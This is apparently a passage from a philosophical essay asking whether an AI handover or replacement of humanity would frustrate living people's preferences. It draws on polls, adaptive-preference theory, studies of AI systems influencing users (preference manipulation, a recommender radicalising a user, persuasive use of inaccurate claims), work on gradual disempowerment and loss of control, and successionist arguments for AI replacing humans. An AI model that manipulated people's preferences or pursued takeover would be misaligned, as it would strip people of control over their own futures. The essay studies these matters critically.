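The question about when to build superhuman AI is more informative. According to the institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Bryson Gillette reports that 30% said "never", so about 34% would accept it with proof of safety and control.

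An AI system that people can control hasn't taken over from them, so some of the 34% may have insisted on control for its own sake and not only for safety. Some of the 30% may have said "never" because they don't believe anyone could prove such a system safe, rather than because they want people to stay in charge. The share of Americans who would object to a safe handover could therefore be well below 30% or well above it.

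The institute has a stake in the results, so it helps to compare them with other polls. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. That points the same way, although someone can think so without wanting to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. The institute also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which only 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. This is compatible with the institute's results, because someone can think extinction would be a good reason not to build something without believing that it is likely.

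Better information doesn't seem to make people less opposed to being replaced. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of the highest scorers, 75% thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This is some evidence against Harsanyi's view that sensible people will give low priority to wishes about the distant future, although the question didn't specify a distant future. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to know that it can. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually likely to favor unrestricted development (46%).

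Suppose these figures held for the whole world. If only the 30% who said "never" wanted people to stay in charge, and nobody wanted the opposite, the ban would have 2.4 billion supporters. Each supporter's wish would have to be worth about 2.1 years of life for the ban to break even. If all 64% wanted it, the figure would be just under one year. So even a large error in counting supporters changes the required value by only about a factor of two. We are far less certain how much each wish is worth, since these polls are consistent with a typical supporter valuing hers at one day of her life or at ten years.

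## Whose preferences count when AI changes what people want

The polls record what people want before they have lived with very capable AI systems for long. If those systems change what people want, a later poll could give the opposite result. Suppose by the time of the handover, people have grown up with AI systems that run their schools and hospitals well, and hardly anyone minds who is in charge. On the inclusive preference view, there is then almost no loss among the living, just as there was none among the contented people of 2300. In this case, though, the systems that take over helped to make people indifferent.

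The same change can happen within one lifetime. Suppose each person now alive cares about whether people direct the world after her death and how convenient life is then. At first she values human direction at 10 and convenience at 4. After ten years of relying on AI systems, she values human direction at 1 and convenience at 8. The handover would bring convenience and remove human direction.

| Preferences used | People stay in charge | Handover | Effect of the handover |
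|---|---|---|---|
| Her first ones | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Her later ones | 1 | 8 | +7 |

The handover is a loss by her original preferences and a slightly larger gain by her later ones. An individualist might hold that a new preference cancels an earlier one if it comes from a considered change of mind, but not if it comes from an illness. They would then have to decide whether ten years of getting used to AI systems is more like a considered change of mind or an illness.

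### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, and with learning from experience. If someone lowered the branch and the fox wanted the grapes again, that would suggest he had adapted rather than learned something about grapes.

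Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what the society has made available. Amartya Sen gives an example from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally worse fed and cared for. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks in Kerala for decades for less pay than men and accepted this as the way things were.

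Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should consider what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. On her view, people living under AI direction could lack something important without missing it. Her view is individualist, but it relies on a list of goods rather than on anyone's preferences.

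Unlike the fox, the people in the example stop valuing human direction while they still have it. They have adjusted to what AI systems have led them to expect. Elster's test could still be useful. If a group of them spent a year managing without AI systems and began to care about human direction again, that would be a reason to distrust their later preferences. Nobody could run this test after an irreversible handover.

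Donald Bruckner replied in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many such preferences are rational. A violinist who loses the use of her left hand may come to love teaching more than she loved performing. It would be absurd to tell her that teaching does her no good because she took it up when she had no alternative. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them. The violinist endorses her preference for teaching, but Jayamma might not endorse hers if she thought about it.

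This seems right about the violinist, but it may not help with the handover. Someone who has come to prefer convenience may also have come to think that sensible people prefer it. She would then endorse her new preference by standards that changed along with it.

### The replacement pill

Richard Arneson avoids the complication that people may be adjusting to hardship by using the example of a pill. He imagines being happily married, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would erase all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so he would be more satisfied over his lifetime.

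If welfare is simply the total satisfaction of a person's preferences, Arneson would be better off taking the pill. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking it would be worse for him if he would rather keep his attachments. Refusing the pill doesn't neglect his future preferences in the way that failing to save for retirement would. A man will have to live on his savings whether or not he thinks about it now, but Arneson will have the new preferences only if he takes the pill.

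One could also say that people have a hidden preference against such changes. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) defends the desire theory against several objections by appealing to preferences that people don't notice. Appealing to hidden preferences helps in ordinary cases, but the post stipulates that the pill's gains outweigh every preference it frustrates, including any hidden ones.

The post instead favors "preference-affecting" views, which give weight to satisfying preferences but not to creating satisfied ones. These views treat possible preferences the way Bennett treats possible people. In the worked example, the woman's first preferences exist whatever the AI systems do to her later ones. If we count only her first preferences, the handover is a loss of 6, and the extra value she later puts on convenience can't make up for it.

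The drawback is that most education creates preferences too. A girl who learns to love the cello gains a preference she would not otherwise have had, and on the strictest version of this view, satisfying it is no reason to teach her. The post mentions a compromise in which new satisfactions count but must exceed the losses by some margin. With a margin of more than 7, even the woman's later preferences would not justify the handover. The post rejects the compromise because it still allows others to impose new preferences on someone who doesn't want them.

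### Rules for choosing between earlier and later preferences

AI developers face this problem in practice, because they train systems to satisfy preferences that the systems can also change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight rules for deciding which preferences such a system should serve. They find that every rule either encourages influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

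A system could serve a person's earlier preferences, which would rule out the handover, but it would then ignore any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers record his preferences, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would later have come to question them. A system that follows this rule can still influence people, too. If Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, the system will push him to become one, although he will hate being one.

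Serving later preferences has the opposite problem. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than improving her diet. She would end up content, but the Alice who asked for help would be horrified. Similarly, if only later preferences count, AI systems could make the handover count as a benefit by first making people want it.

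A compromise is to judge each period of a person's life by the preferences she has then. For a handover after her death, we would have to follow Pitcher and assign the loss or gain to the years when she has the relevant preference. Suppose the woman lives for 40 more years, ten with her first preferences and 30 with her later ones. The total is:

10 × (−6) + 30 × 7 = +150

If her preferences had never changed, the total would have been 40 × (−6) = −240. This rule therefore gives AI systems a reason to change her preferences as early as possible. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. By the third video, his ratings add up to +100. They argue that systems trained to maximize clicks over time follow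 roughly this rule.

The accounting formula has a related flaw, because it counts only frustrations. Suppose we also multiply each preference's strength by the number of years the woman has it. If she keeps her first preferences and people stay in charge, her wish for convenience is frustrated for 40 years, a loss of 4 × 40 = 160. If her preferences change and the handover happens, the loss is 10 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 130, so the formula favors changing her preferences. If we counted satisfactions instead, she would have 400 in the first case and 280 in the second, so leaving her preferences alone would be better. Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether duration should count at all.

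Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's earlier and later selves rather like members of a group who have to decide together. He takes a weighted average of what they value. If the woman's first preferences get weight w and her later ones get 1 − w, the handover is a loss whenever:

6w > 7(1 − w)

This means that w has to be above about 0.54. With equal weights, the handover is narrowly a gain.

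Pettigrew lets people give more weight to selves who have more in common with them, and he thinks we owe something to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from. But the first idea again makes the answer depend on when the woman asks. She has little in common at the start with the person she will be ten years later, so each may give the other's preferences little weight. Using the same method, she could conclude in one year that she should oppose the handover and in another that she should welcome it.

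Another approach is to use the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This would help if AI systems had deceived her. But in the example, she may know all the facts at both dates and simply care differently about human direction and convenience. Carroll and colleagues say that picking one set of preferences as the correct one requires a value judgment, and that a system serving that set may still push the person away from it, as it does with Derek. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, denies that a desire theorist needs such corrections. He defends a theory that counts people's actual desires, and argues that ill-informed and artificially aroused desires don't undermine it.

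The strictest rule allows only what she would approve of under both her earlier and her later preferences. It forbids the handover, which is a loss by her earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues propose a version in which the system's behavior must be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. But this version can rule out an improvement because of preferences she never forms. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because the conspiracy theorist he might become wants the videos and the ordinary Bob doesn't.

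We can't use any of these rules to tell whether a change of preference was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's numbers would also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a teacher might assign difficult novels that a student hates at first and later loves. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know how the change came about, which the numbers don't show.

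### Evidence that AI systems influence people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form distorted beliefs, let Claude make her value judgments, or act against her own values. On a test set, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one severity level of a human rater's.

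Only about 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that people were spying on them.

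Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions that users seemed to regret in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". They found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted.

They warn that this doesn't show it never happens. They saw single conversations and could usually detect such a change only if the user expressed regret before the conversation ended. This limitation is serious here because someone who has stopped caring about human direction has no reason to regret it.

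In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, problematic conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the increase reflects changes in the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide in Claude. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. Developers who train systems on such ratings could therefore reward the influence that Carroll and colleagues worry about.

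Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

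The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also influenced people's actions in a later experiment, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

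Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These participants had typically spent about 14 minutes in each conversation, whereas many people now use AI systems every day. Repeated conversations might keep renewing the effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

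### Changed opinions and changed preferences

People can change their opinions without changing what they fundamentally want. Suppose Rosa wants human doctors to run hospitals because she thinks AI systems make more mistakes. An AI system persuades her that AI systems make fewer, and she changes her mind. She wanted patients to be safe before the conversation and still does. If we count only what people want for its own sake, it makes no difference whether we use her preferences from before or after the conversation.

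Tomas used to want people to run hospitals, even if patients did slightly worse. After years of excellent care from AI systems, he no longer sees why it matters who runs them. He hasn't learned that he was wrong about any fact, and correcting his beliefs wouldn't bring the old preference back. The rules above give different results for people like Tomas, and the worked example assumes that nearly everyone becomes like him.

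The persuasion experiments seem to be mostly about people like Rosa. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuaders who made the greatest number of factual claims had the largest effects, and that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited AI systems to messages of human length and speed, the systems made far fewer claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. These results suggest the systems changed what people believed, though people may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

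Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by asking participants who should direct civilization if people would be equally well off either way. They could ask again after participants had used an AI system regularly for months, then correct any false claims the system had made and ask a third time. If the corrections restored the earlier answers, the system had changed opinions; otherwise, it may have changed something more basic. Neither study did this, so there is little direct evidence on whether AI systems make people care less about human direction for its own sake.

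### Cultural drift

Preferences could also change without any AI system persuading anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe culture as a collection of ideas, practices and values that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But until now, all of them have needed people to pass them on, and a community that adopted sufficiently destructive ideas tended to collapse or lose out to its rivals, which limited how harmful a culture could become.

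AI systems could weaken this limit in two ways. If they write, select and circulate most of what people read and watch, an idea can spread because it suits AI systems, whether or not it is good for people. They can also produce and test variations on ideas much faster than people can, so societies would have less time to learn which ones are dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI companions, tutors and entertainers for ordinary reasons, such as low cost and unlimited patience. Each choice may be sensible, but together they leave people with less influence over the culture that shapes their children's preferences.

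This is a theoretical argument, and the limit it describes has never been very strict. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that flourished by their own standards. Still, the argument explains how a whole generation could grow up not caring who is in charge without anyone having deceived or pressured them, so a rule against manipulating people wouldn't prevent this.

Cultural drift also makes it harder to choose between earlier and later preferences. People who grow up indifferent have no earlier preference to appeal to. One rule that Carroll and colleagues consider uses the preferences people would have had without the AI system, but nobody knows what those would be for someone whose parents, teachers and favorite stories all came under its influence. A culture without AI isn't neutral either. As Kulveit and colleagues note, the modern Western belief that individual freedom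 is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. The wish for people to direct civilization also came from a culture, so an individualist can't dismiss later preferences just because a culture produced them.

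## Whether an AI-built future frustrates the interests of people now alive

Suppose AI systems don't change what people want, and those who hope humanity will run its own affairs keep that hope until they die. Whether an AI-built future frustrates that hope depends on the kind of future. In the replacement future, humans die out and AI systems continue civilization without them. In the retirement future, humans go on living comfortably, but AI systems make the decisions that shape events. In the delegation future, humans decide where civilization should go and AI systems do nearly all the work.

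The handover case could lead to either replacement or retirement, because it leaves open whether anyone is born after the people now alive have died. To keep early deaths out of the comparison, we can assume that under replacement people would have fewer and fewer children until the last person dies of old age.

### Losing power and keeping control

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes several ways AI systems could disempower people. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

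In the retirement future, people are completely disenfranchised but not incapacitated, because they live well. It is harder to say whether AI systems also dominate them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how his players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and to help their careers. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. AI rulers might be like this coach if people could dismiss them. Otherwise, the rulers could override people at any time, which some philosophers call domination even if the rulers never do it.

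Replacement also disenfranchises humanity, since people who don't exist can't influence anything. Bales mentions a possible exception, in which humans make a plan and AI systems carry it out after humanity is gone. This might satisfy someone who wants humanity's goals to prevail, but it wouldn't satisfy the retired nurse, who wants later people to choose their own course.

The delegation future may also be worse than it sounds. If one dictator ran the world through obedient AI systems, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, but almost everyone would be powerless. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that control always depends on who has it and at what level. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not "a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably.

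Suppose voters choose between two national plans, but the AI systems that wrote the plans made sure both would lead to the same result. These voters live in the retirement future even though they hold elections, because their votes can't change the result. By contrast, people who don't understand how AI systems cure diseases can still be in control if they choose which diseases to cure, can change their minds, and reliably get the cures.

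### Replacement by AI and replacement by children

Many people who want to slow down AI argue that an enormous number of people may live good lives if humanity survives, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than getting new technology a few years sooner. This argument makes sense for an asteroid that would leave the Earth lifeless. But some utilitarians object that it doesn't obviously apply to AI, because AI systems that replaced us could build a civilization of their own. If those systems were conscious and lived well, the future might be just as valuable as one with humans in it.

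Some writers compare replacement by AI with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone who ran the world in 1850 has died, and people who didn't exist then run it now. In both cases, one group of intelligent beings disappears and another carries on. Anyone who accepts generational replacement but regards replacement by AI as a catastrophe needs some reason besides loyalty to the human species.

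One possible reason to prefer human successors is that AI systems might not be conscious, might suffer, or might pursue goals with no value. Defenders of the argument agree that any of these would matter, but say nobody has shown them to be likely. They think we should suspend judgment, since AI successors might turn out much better or much worse than human ones.

However, we know that humans can have lives worth living, whereas we don't know whether an AI system can have a life at all. Humans who stay in charge could also create AI successors later, if they learned that such beings would flourish, but nobody could reverse the replacement of humans by AI. Defenders of replacement reply that humans might never use this option well. Few people are utilitarians, and most would probably spend the world's resources on themselves and their families.

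People who reject utilitarianism may also think that gentle replacement is no loss. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. On "equivalence views", which Torres favors with some qualifications, extinction is bad only insofar as going extinct causes suffering or cuts lives short. Torres imagines an AI system that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over 120 years. If the system used good arguments and nobody was coerced, an equivalence theorist would presumably not object. On "further-loss views", the absence of humanity is bad in addition to any harm done along the way.

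The inclusive preference view doesn't fit either description. Torres suggests that being extinct might not be bad because nobody would be around to suffer from it. But the nurse lived before the extinction, and if the dead can lose something, she loses by humanity's absence even though nobody suffered as humanity died out. Gentle replacement may also cause suffering if, as Torres and Scheffler both expect, people despair at knowing that humanity is about to end.

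The comparison with children also leaves out what people want. A grandmother usually wants her grandchildren to outlive her, so her wish is fulfilled when they do. Replacement by AI could therefore frustrate living people's preferences in a way that replacement by the next human generation doesn't, even if the two are equally good from an impartial point of view.

### Longer lives for people now alive

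Defenders of the replacement argument can accept this and point out that living people also want other things, including to stay alive. An AI system powerful enough to replace humanity could probably also transform medicine. If we care about people now alive rather than the species, they say, we should hesitate to delay AI, because many of them would die waiting for its cures.

Bostrom (2026) develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He takes a person-affecting stance, meaning that he considers only how the outcomes would affect particular people, in this case those who already exist. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

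A simple calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose a woman has 40 years left. Superintelligence would give her 400 years if it went well and kill everyone immediately if it went badly. If p is the probability that it goes badly, it increases her life expectancy whenever:

(1 − p) × 400 > 40

So she gains on average at any risk below 90%.

This leaves out her wish for humanity to continue. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people have preferences a count of life-years doesn't capture, and Bostrom agreed. We can add the wish by letting h be its value to her in years of life. Assume that humanity continues if nobody builds superintelligence or if superintelligence goes well. The condition becomes:

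(1 − p) × (400 + h) > 40 + h

The table shows the highest risk she should accept. The second row assumes that 400 years would be worth only twice as much to her as 40, since the later centuries might matter less to her now.

| | No wish about humanity | Wish worth 10 years | Wish worth 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 years worth the full 400 | 90% | 88% | 72% |
| 400 years worth only 80 | 50% | 44% | 22% |

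If an extra century is worth as much to her as the first, the wish makes little difference unless it is very strong. The wish matters more if the value of extra life falls quickly. The economist Chad Jones found something similar in his models of AI's benefits, where the risk worth taking for greater wealth depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. In those models, longer lives can justify large risks even when extra wealth can't.

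These figures compare superintelligence now with never having it, whereas most people who favor delay want it later and safer. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 15% to 5%, and the woman has an 8% chance of dying in the meantime. With no discount for later years, she can expect about 359 years of life if developers wait and 340 if they don't. If waiting would cut the risk only to 12%, she can expect about 333 years with the delay, so she is better off without it. Concern for people now alive therefore favors speed only if a delay would reduce the risk only slightly.

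In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says he isn't claiming that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a fuller view. He also warns that the paper leaves out other important factors. One of these is the effect on later generations, who would lose most of humanity's future.

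If AI systems greatly extended the nurse's life, as in the medical argument, she might still be alive when they took over. She would then lose something during her lifetime, and the individualist would no longer have to show that the dead can be harmed.

### Preferences that nobody has yet

A critic of the replacement argument can object that existing people want humanity to continue, and that future AI systems have no preferences to set against this wish because they don't exist. They also won't be worse off if nobody builds them. The critic compares humanity to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer from never existing, but the couple want a baby, and that is a reason to have one.

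This reply relies on the procreation asymmetry, which Bennett's rule also supports. According to the asymmetry, we have a reason not to create miserable people but no matching reason to create happy ones. If this is true, the happiness of a trillion AI systems is no reason to create them, so it can't outweigh what living people want.

A third participant in the debate objects that this doesn't justify considering only living people. If there will be successors of one kind or another, their frustrated preferences will be real, so we should care which successors would have fewer frustrated preferences. The table gives an example in which higher numbers mean more frustration.

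| | People now alive | Successors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human successors | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| AI successors | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| No successors | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If we count only people now alive, human successors are best. If we count successors too, AI successors are better than human ones. But then having no successors is better than either, the same strange result the accounting formula gave when it included everyone who might ever live.

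The objector avoids this by holding that we have no reason either to create or to prevent a life that is good on balance. The number of frustrated preferences then matters only when we choose between futures that both contain somebody. The critic answers that we always have the option of creating nobody, which would be best if humans and AI systems would both have bad lives.

That doesn't seem to be enough, because McMahan's objection to Bennett's rule also applies here. Suppose a couple at a fertility clinic will have a child from one of two embryos, one of which would become a child with a painful illness. Most people would say the couple have a reason to choose the healthy embryo, even though they could also have no child. If so, the quality of successors' lives matters too.

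Living people's preferences about their successors needn't outweigh everything else. Most people wouldn't say that a couple must use a stranger's embryo whenever that child would be slightly happier than their own. Similarly, living people's preferences could settle the choice between human and AI successors if both would live about equally well. If AI successors would live vastly better, the individualist would have to decide how much better their lives must be to outweigh the wishes of people now alive.

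The critic's reply also fails once AI systems with preferences exist. An individualist would then have to count these systems' wishes about the future alongside everyone else's. If those wishes could outweigh ours by number alone, developers could decide the outcome by creating billions of systems that wanted to be in charge. That would be much like changing people's preferences to make the handover acceptable, and an individualist has similar reasons to object.

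### Whether wanting human successors is speciesist

Speciesism means giving someone's interests less weight because of their species. People who welcome AI successors often accuse those who don't of speciesism. They suggest replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments against AI successors, and asking whether the arguments then seem to favor an arbitrary group.

In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to AI successors because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family to strangers with similar traits. She can prefer her family without claiming that it matters more than other people's.

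Opponents reply that biology also gives us a desire to hurt our rivals, which we try to overcome. A racist could also say that he just prefers his own kind. The comparison with family isn't enough to answer these objections, because people have used it to defend both harmless and terrible preferences.

Whether acting on such a preference wrongs anyone depends on what it involves doing to others. A couple who want a child of their own don't wrong a child they never have, but they badly wrong an adopted child if they mistreat her because she isn't related to them. Similarly, people who decline to create AI successors aren't giving anyone's interests less weight, because those successors never exist to have interests. The charge is more serious in the delegation future, where AI systems do all the work. If those systems have preferences and humans ignore them, the humans may be dominating the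 systems in Bales's sense. An individualist who cares about every preference can't treat that future as ideal just because humans are in charge.

### Whether AI successors could be humanity

Some philosophers would deny that humanity ends in the replacement future. As Finneron-Burns explains, Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord says his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Under these definitions, humanity could survive the death of every human being. Torres warns that two people may therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one of them is trying to build the beings that would replace us.

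Finneron-Burns tests these definitions with a case in which people upload their minds to machines. The uploads make discoveries, create art and enjoy their lives, perhaps for much longer than we do. If humanity consists of what humans can achieve, then humanity continues in this case. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than we do, we should bring about our own extinction to free up resources for them.

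Her own definition of humanity includes human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so it excludes uploads and AI systems. To explain why bodies should matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. From the universe's point of view, it may not matter whether humans or robots write symphonies, but we feel a kinship with our own species.

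This supports the individualist more than the holist. If human bodies matter because we care about them, their importance seems to depend on our attachment to them. A holist who wants to exclude AI successors still has to explain what human bodies add to humanity's value.

For the individualist, whether an AI-built future frustrates people's interests depends mostly on what they want, not on how we define humanity. A man who dies hoping that his son will inherit the family farm doesn't get what he wanted if a company buys it and renames itself after the family. Likewise, if the nurse wants human beings to carry on, calling AI systems human won't satisfy her wish. But another person might be content with any successors who had learned from us and loved what we loved, and AI systems could give him everything he hoped for. Uploading is a special case, because a successful upload might be the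 same person as someone now alive. If so, she would not have been replaced, and she could help direct events herself.

### The dispute over welcoming AI successors

People who think AI should take humanity's place are called successionists. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary that strongly opposes them, describes two groups. Accelerationists want more intelligence in the universe and think that natural selection favors it. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for example, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and we should not resist it. Utilitarian successionists want more happiness and think AI systems may be able to experience far more of it than humans can.

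Inevitability is a weak reason to welcome something. Everyone dies, but we don't usually conclude that doctors should stop trying to delay death. The utilitarian argument is stronger. If an AI system could turn the same resources into a thousand times as much happiness as a human could, it seems selfish to keep nearly everything for ourselves. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein also argues that AI systems that reflect carefully may be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly.

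The commentary replies that this reasoning treats AI systems as "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain so much from every resource that utilitarians would have to give them everything. It says most people find that conclusion appalling. It instead recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others' welfare in proportion to how closely connected we are to them. This explains why parents may favor their children and humans may favor humans. But it could also justify caring much less about foreigners, so it needs some limit on partiality.

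AI Frontiers also reports a compromise from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which AI systems that benefit enormously from resources receive 99.99% of them and humans keep 0.01%. The commentary compares the humans' share to a terrarium, but 0.01% of the Milky Way would still include millions of stars, far more than humanity has now. Whether living people would lose by this arrangement depends less on the size of the share than on who governs it. If humans governed it themselves, the nurse might have most of what she wanted.

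It is unclear how many successionists there are. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are his own estimates, not survey results. The commentary mainly warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of extinction to protect a much happier future for AI. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction itself, so its prediction about what they would do under pressure is a conjecture.

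*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests one reason such views may spread whether or not they are true. The risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that our replacement would be heroic or desirable. This may explain some people's enthusiasm, but it doesn't refute their arguments, just as the evolutionary explanation of why we favor our own kind doesn't show whether we should.

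The commentary argues that a small group shouldn't impose on everyone a future that most people reject. Individualists who count every preference can easily agree, but they must also count the preferences of successionists, which would be frustrated if humans stayed in charge. Holists can also object to imposing that future, but they can't treat the majority's opinion as proof that humanity is worth more than its successors.

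### Verdicts on the three futures

The table assumes that people now alive live well until they die, that each future begins after that, and that whoever comes next also lives well. It also assumes that the dead can lose something. Epicurus denied this, and anyone who agrees with him should say that none of these futures harms people now alive.

The sooner the retirement future began, the more people now alive would be worse off. Someone who wants a say in how her own society is run has a preference about her own life, and AI rule would frustrate that preference while she was still alive to care about it.

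| | Replacement | Retirement | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive preference view | Yes: people who wanted human successors, and people who wanted humans to direct events | Yes: people who wanted humans to direct events, but not those who only wanted humanity to survive | Yes, though probably few: people who wanted AI systems in charge, or wanted humans to do the work themselves |
| Own-life restriction | Yes: people whose life's work needed human successors | Yes: people who worked to keep humans in charge, such as the campaigner | Yes, though probably few: people who worked to put AI systems in charge |
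| Excluding external preferences | No interest that counts: people who wanted human successors may lose, but their wish gets no weight | No interest that counts: people who wanted humans in charge may lose, but their wish gets no weight | No interest that counts: people who wanted AI systems in charge may lose, but their wish gets no weight |
| Holism | Not necessarily anyone's, but humanity's value is lost unless AI successors can carry it on | Not necessarily anyone's, but something is lost if self-government is part of humanity's value | Not necessarily anyone's, and humanity keeps its value unless part of it lay in doing the work |
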